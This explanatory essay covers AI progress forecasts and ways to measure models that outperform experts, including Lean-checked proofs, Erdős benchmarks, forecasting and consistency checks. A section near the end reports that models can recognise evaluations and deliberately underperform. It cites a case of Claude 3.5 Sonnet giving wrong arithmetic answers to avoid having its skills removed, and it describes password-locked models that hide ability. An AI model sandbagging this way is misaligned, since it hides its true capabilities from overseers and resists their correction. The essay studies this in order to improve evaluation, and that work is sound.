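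Some evidence comes from GPT-6.2 Astra, the first model that OpenAI has released after rating it High for AI self-improvement. In the 2025 version of the company's safety framework, that level corresponded to giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. In one of the tests, a model has to reduce the time needed to train a small language model to a set level of prediction accuracy, so the test directly measures the ability to improve training efficiency. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi calls Astra's gain on this test "a huge jump". But the test uses a small model, and Gundlach and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that success at that scale carries over to the largest training runs.

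Other results for GPT-6.2 Astra are less dramatic. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work and 9 points higher on a test of scientific work, both at less than a third of the cost. Lower costs let a developer run more AI researchers at once. thezvi says there are too few data points to tell whether the model is on OpenAI's capability trend or above it. The security company Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra in hacking.

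A feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research doesn't necessarily make progress accelerate. Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, because the easy ideas have gone. If the models that result from each doubling make research 1.3 times as fast, the next doubling takes 15% longer. If they make it twice as fast, the next doubling takes 25% less time and the one after that is quicker still, so progress accelerates by itself.

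The evidence so far suggests that the feedback loop is still too weak to cause a runaway process. Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration, which would mean fitting two years of progress into one, but its finding is compatible with a smaller acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026, before GPT-6.2 Astra, that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough. Both results are good evidence that a runaway process had not already begun. They are weaker evidence about 2027, because the strength of the loop depends on how good the models are, and they are improving quickly.

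### Reasons to expect less

Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027, partly because of his estimates of how expensive it is to improve models through reinforcement learning and longer thinking. When developers first applied reinforcement learning to reasoning models, it used only a small share of their compute, so they could increase it enormously without spending much more in total. Once it uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase costs nearly as much as any other way of scaling up. This is a strong argument about gains from reinforcement learning, but the fall in pretraining loss during 2026 weakens it as a forecast of overall progress, because gains from pretraining have started to grow again.

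Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks that language models are the wrong path to human-level intelligence because text contains too little of what people know about the physical world. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^14 bytes of data through the eyes, roughly as much as the text used to train a large language model. He also argues that a model that writes one token at a time will eventually go wrong because small errors accumulate. He would rather train systems to predict how abstract features of the world change than to predict exact words or pixels.

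The argument about accumulating errors is weaker than it was, since models now complete tasks that take people many hours and often correct their own mistakes. The argument about the physical world is harder to dismiss, because a model's ability to prove theorems is no evidence that it could repair a boiler. But a model can far surpass the best experts at mathematics or engineering design without a child's understanding of objects. LeCun could therefore be right about human-level intelligence in his sense, even if present methods produce a model that outperforms experts at most intellectual work.

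### Inputs, returns and dates

Some of these disagreements are about inputs, such as how much power and how many chips developers can get, how long the supply of good text will last, and whether AI will greatly increase the supply of research ideas. Pachocki's claim about an avalanche in 2027 is about inputs, and Anthropic's and Cunningham's findings bear directly on it. People who disagree about inputs could still agree on what a model with a given loss would be able to do.

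LeCun's objection concerns the returns from more computation. He could accept every forecast of how much computation will be available and still deny that it would produce the right kind of intelligence. Pachocki's claim about the range from 0.68 to 0.70 also concerns returns, because it is a prediction about what lower loss will bring. Ord's view concerns both returns and the supply of computation, since he thinks that each gain needs far more computation than the last and that developers can't keep paying for it.

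The published dates reflect these differences and refer to different events. Pachocki said advances in pretraining could come "as soon as 2027", which is an early possibility, not his estimate of the most likely date. In 2025 he expected "substantial progress" towards autonomous AI research by the end of the decade. OpenAI predicted that AI would make small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says your routine work is too mundane for you to notice*. AI's mathematical results in 2026 make that forecast look cautious.

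Researchers outside the leading companies have tended to give later dates. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, 2,778 AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When the question was instead when machines could fully automate every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. The survey predates most of the progress described here. The two questions describe nearly the same achievement, but the change of wording moved the date by 69 years, far more than the gap between Pachocki's forecasts and those of most of his critics.

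## How could a model that outperforms every expert be measured?

If a model surpassed the best experts, those experts might have trouble confirming it. Specialists usually test a model by writing hard questions and comparing its answers with their own, which works only while they know more than the model does.

FrontierMath's hardest level, Tier 4, shows how quickly a test of this kind can become too easy. It consists of research-level mathematics problems with definite answers. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a revised Tier 4 with 43 problems. But even if 42% of the original Tier 4 answers had been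 wrong, correcting them would have raised a 5% score to only about 9%.

Errors in an answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose the key is wrong on 3% of questions and a model is wrong on 1%. They will disagree on about 4% of questions, and the model will be right in three out of four of those cases, but it will still score only 96%. A model that makes a tenth as many mistakes will score 96.9%, less than one percentage point higher.

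Examiners don't have to rely on their own knowledge if an answer is easier to check than to find. Anyone can confirm that 1,009 × 1,013 = 1,022,117 with one multiplication. Someone who has only the product and tries the prime numbers in order will have to test 169 of them to find a factor.

### Problems that nobody has solved

Mathematicians sometimes look for an object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that is hard to find but that a program can check quickly. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe two benchmarks built from such problems. They point out that most open problems instead require a proof of a general statement, and that some of the objects sought may not exist. One benchmark's creators estimate that 10–40% of its problems have no solution.

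Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark requires a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing Paul Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures that he considered especially interesting and difficult. All were unsolved in August 2026. A model can either prove or disprove each one, so the test is fair even if some of the conjectures are false.

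Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five models, each given one attempt per problem with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets, which raised the total to five.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
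| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Epoch AI spent over $220,000, but the successful attempts cost less than $5,400 altogether. Nearly all the money went on failures, including 172 attempts at problems that Astra never solved. A company that published only the five solutions and their costs would make its model look about forty times cheaper than it was. The mathematician Terence Tao, in a 2026 lecture quoted by Adamczewski and Bloom, complained that at AI companies "successes are announced and failures are not."

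Two successes are too few to estimate the model's success rate precisely, since a true rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 10% could plausibly produce that result. But a score of 3% is better than it sounds, because a person with the same $300 budget would probably score zero. That money might buy a few hours of a leading mathematician's time, and specialists have failed to solve most of these problems for decades.

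Failure to produce a Lean proof is harder to interpret than success, because the budget may run out while a model is translating a correct argument into Lean. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about repeated distances in the plane, its written proof took 18 pages. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's standard library lacked a deep result that the written proof could cite.

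A set of open problems also becomes less useful as its problems are solved. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's October release of mathematical results. Later models may learn those solutions in training. Epoch AI can exclude the solved problems when it compares newer models, but that leaves fewer problems to test them on.

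Even a problem that everyone believes is open may have a forgotten solution. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, claimed GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom objected that the model had only found published solutions he hadn't known about.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean can check a proof that no person could follow. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. This check doesn't depend on the reason for taking the step, so it works even if the model that wrote the proof is far more intelligent than its examiners.

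The largest test of this method so far began on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, announced that they had "full confidence" in the proof. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists the four things they checked:

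- The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, where experts had examined it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
- The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
- Every step is valid. Several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the exported proof, so a bug in one program is unlikely to explain the result.

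Only the formal statement still depends on human judgement. If it contained a subtle mistake, the kernel could correctly accept a proof of the wrong theorem. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described the Mathlib version of the statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before Alpöge's announcement, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit his proof.

In early December, the Claude-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis had passed the computer checks, but no one fully understood it. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided whether to award the prize. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the institute's rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians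 and a wait of at least two years.

The proof is excellent evidence that Alpöge and Claude together did something no mathematician had managed in 167 years, but weaker evidence of what Claude can do alone. Alpöge says he steered the work towards a promising approach and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also quotes his admission that he announced the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". To separate their contributions, someone would have to give the same model to other mathematicians and run it without any mathematician.

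OpenAI's 722 manuscripts are harder to assess because only about 300 of them, or 42%, have Lean proofs. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech et al. consider normal for mathematics at this level. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*, researchers also found nonsensical explanations and results that others had already published.

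A computer-checked proof in Lean doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. OpenAI published both for its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof and the paper don't match. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but a mathematician who spends months on the paper may be studying an argument that no computer has checked.

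Many mathematicians complain that papers from AI companies are almost impossible to understand. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports that the Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, rejected OpenAI's claim that its release advances the subject and called for a return to science that "centres human understanding". This is a strong objection to how OpenAI publishes its work, but a weaker one to the claim that its model is very capable, because a proof can be valid without being readable. Readability does matter for judging how original a proof's ideas are. As Adamczewski and Bloom note, experts may need a long time to tell an important new idea from a clever combination of old ones, and they can't begin until they understand the proof.

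### Forecasts and unpublished experiments

Outside mathematics, examiners can ask a model to forecast things that nobody knows yet, such as next month's inflation, and score the forecasts once the results are known. The model can't have seen the answers beforehand, and examiners can score its forecasts even if they find its reasoning strange.

But chance affects the outcomes, so it takes many questions to identify the better forecaster. On independent events with a 70% chance, a model that forecasts 70% beats one that forecasts 80% by an average of 0.01 on the Brier score, while chance typically shifts the difference on a single question by about 0.09. It takes roughly 340 questions for the expected gap to be twice the random error in the average. Models become harder to rank as they approach the best possible forecast. If the less accurate model forecasts 75% instead of 80%, it takes about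 1,340 questions.

Finished but unpublished experiments offer quicker answers. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Luke Hewitt and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the effects measured in 70 survey experiments. It did so at least as accurately as human forecasters, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies, which could not have been in its training data.

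Most experiments turn out roughly as people in the field expect, which weakens this method. If 90% of results are unsurprising, a model that always predicts the expected result will score 90% without any special insight. A test of superhuman ability should therefore concentrate on the results that surprised the experimenters. Some of those results will come from experimental errors, so other laboratories would first have to repeat the experiments.

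### Contests between models

In chess and Go, the rules determine who has won, so nobody has to understand the moves to score a game. An Elo scale can continue far beyond the best human because each new program only has to play the one before it. If every program wins 75% of its games against its predecessor, each step adds 400 × log₁₀(3), or 191 points. A program ten steps above the human champion would lead by about 1,900 points.

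A long ladder like this assumes that a player who beats the champion would also beat everyone the champion beats. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, 2023) showed that this assumption can fail. A program trained to exploit KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, won more than 97% of their games. It won by luring KataGo into serious blunders, though it was not good at Go in general, and human experts could learn to do the same. KataGo's rating accurately summarized its results against ordinary opponents but did not reveal this weakness.

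Few scientific tasks have rules that determine a winner. If people vote on which of two research plans is better, the result again depends on their judgement, and they may choose the more persuasive plan over the better one.

### Consistency checks

Examiners can sometimes prove a model wrong without knowing the right answer. Suppose a model gives a 40% chance that an event will happen by 2030 and a 35% chance that it will happen by 2035. Anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2035, so the second probability can't be lower. At least one forecast must be off by 2.5 percentage points or more.

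In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed checking whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. They found that a superhuman chess program gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 predicted that sporting records would get better and then worse, although a record can't get worse. An AI judge granted bail to a defendant only after the researchers added a crime to the defendant's criminal history.

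Consistency checks work at any level of ability, and running thousands of them takes little compute. But they can only find errors. A model whose answers are false but consistent will pass, and a developer can train a model to give matching answers without making them more accurate. We should expect a very capable model to contradict itself rarely, but a low rate of contradictions can't show that a model is very capable.

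### Tests that models write

By February 2026, some commentators had proposed testing a model by having it write exam questions. Human experts should be unable to answer the questions, even with search engines and other AI models, but the answers should be easy to verify once the model gives them. A model that could do this reliably would know or be able to work out things that people can't.

The test as first stated is too easy, because a simple program can pass it without any intelligence. The program can multiply two secret 300-digit primes and ask for the factors, which no expert could find but anyone could check. The test must therefore also require the model to solve its own questions without the answer key. A fresh copy of the model, with no memory of how it wrote the questions, could take the test.

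Models could also be compared by having them test each other in the same way. If model A answers most of B's questions and B answers few of A's, A is probably more capable, and people would only have to check the answers. But each model's questions would tend to favor its own strengths, so examiners would need to set the subject, and it would have to be one in which people can check the answers.

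### Models that recognise a test

All these methods assume a model is trying to do well. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models are probably better at this.

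A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, which can mislead anyone measuring its honesty. For measuring ability, the bigger danger is that it deliberately does worse, which researchers call sandbagging. In a 2024 test by the research organisation Apollo Research, Claude 3.5 Sonnet deliberately gave wrong answers to arithmetic questions after being given a document stating that developers would remove its arithmetic skills if it scored above 50%.

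Further training can often expose hidden ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the full ability without the password. Reinforcement learning often worked too when the researchers could only mark answers. However, these models had learned a simple rule and did not actively resist the training. On a task that people can neither do nor mark, examiners would have no demonstrations or marks to train the model with.

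Sandbagging can make a model's failures very weak evidence of its limits, but its successes still show what it can do. A model can't fake a valid Lean proof, even if it detects that it is being tested. Researchers who want to show that a model surpasses people can therefore rely on results like the Riemann proof. A regulator enforcing a limit like the one OpenAI proposed has a harder job, because it has to show that a model is not more capable than it appears.

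### Questions whose answers nobody can check

Much expert work has no proof, no winner and no timely result. A plan to reform a country's pensions may take forty years to succeed or fail, and economists will still disagree about the cause. Examiners usually rely on expert opinion instead, which is slow even when the experts can judge the work. In the second round of First Proof, a test based on mathematicians' own unpublished results, thirty referees reviewed 39 proofs from four AI systems, with two or three referees per proof. That is between 78 and 117 reviews for ten problems, and the organisers would need a similar effort for every new group of models.

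Researchers can partly solve this problem by practising ways of judging a model on questions where someone does know the answer. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Samuel Bowman and colleagues gave non-experts an unreliable AI assistant and difficult questions to which the researchers had the answers. The non-experts did better with the assistant than either they or the assistant did alone. Experiments like this can show which ways of judging a more knowledgeable model tend to work, but researchers have to assume that the same ways will still work when nobody knows the answer, because they can't test that directly.

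### Altman's claim about scientists

At a conference in Abu Dhabi in early November 2026, Sam Altman claimed that AI had overtaken leading scientists since the start of the year. Reports differ on what he meant. The Express Tribune's *AI models mostly smarter than top scientists, OpenAI's Altman says* (2026) reports the claim that AI is ahead of the best scientists in most respects. Anadolu Agency's *OpenAI CEO'su Altman yapay zekanın şu an çoğu bilim insanından zeki olduğunu* (2026) reports a much weaker claim, that AI is ahead of most scientists. Dir.bg's *Сам Алтман твърди, че изкуственият интелект вече е по-умен от най-добрите учени* also reports the stronger claim and adds that Altman offered no concrete evidence.

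To support the stronger claim, independent researchers would need to list the kinds of work scientists do, such as choosing a question, designing an experiment, explaining an odd result and proving a theorem. They would choose tasks that no model had tried, drawn from several sciences, and give the same tasks to a model and to leading scientists with equal tools and budgets. Judges would compare the results without knowing which were the model's, and the researchers would publish every failure. If the model's true win rate were 60%, the researchers would need about a hundred comparisons to show with reasonable confidence that it wins more than half, and about five hundred to show this separately for each of five sciences.

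The published evidence comes mostly from mathematics, where it is strong. But mathematics is also the most favourable case, because a computer can check the answers during both training and testing. A model that proves the Riemann hypothesis may still be worse than a good biologist at noticing a contaminated sample.

Altman's claim is also about a change over ten months, which researchers could test by running the best model from January 2026 on the same tasks. If he is right, that model should lose most of the comparisons with leading scientists that the newer model wins. On 1 December he went further, saying that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). The same experiment could test that prediction once the models are available.
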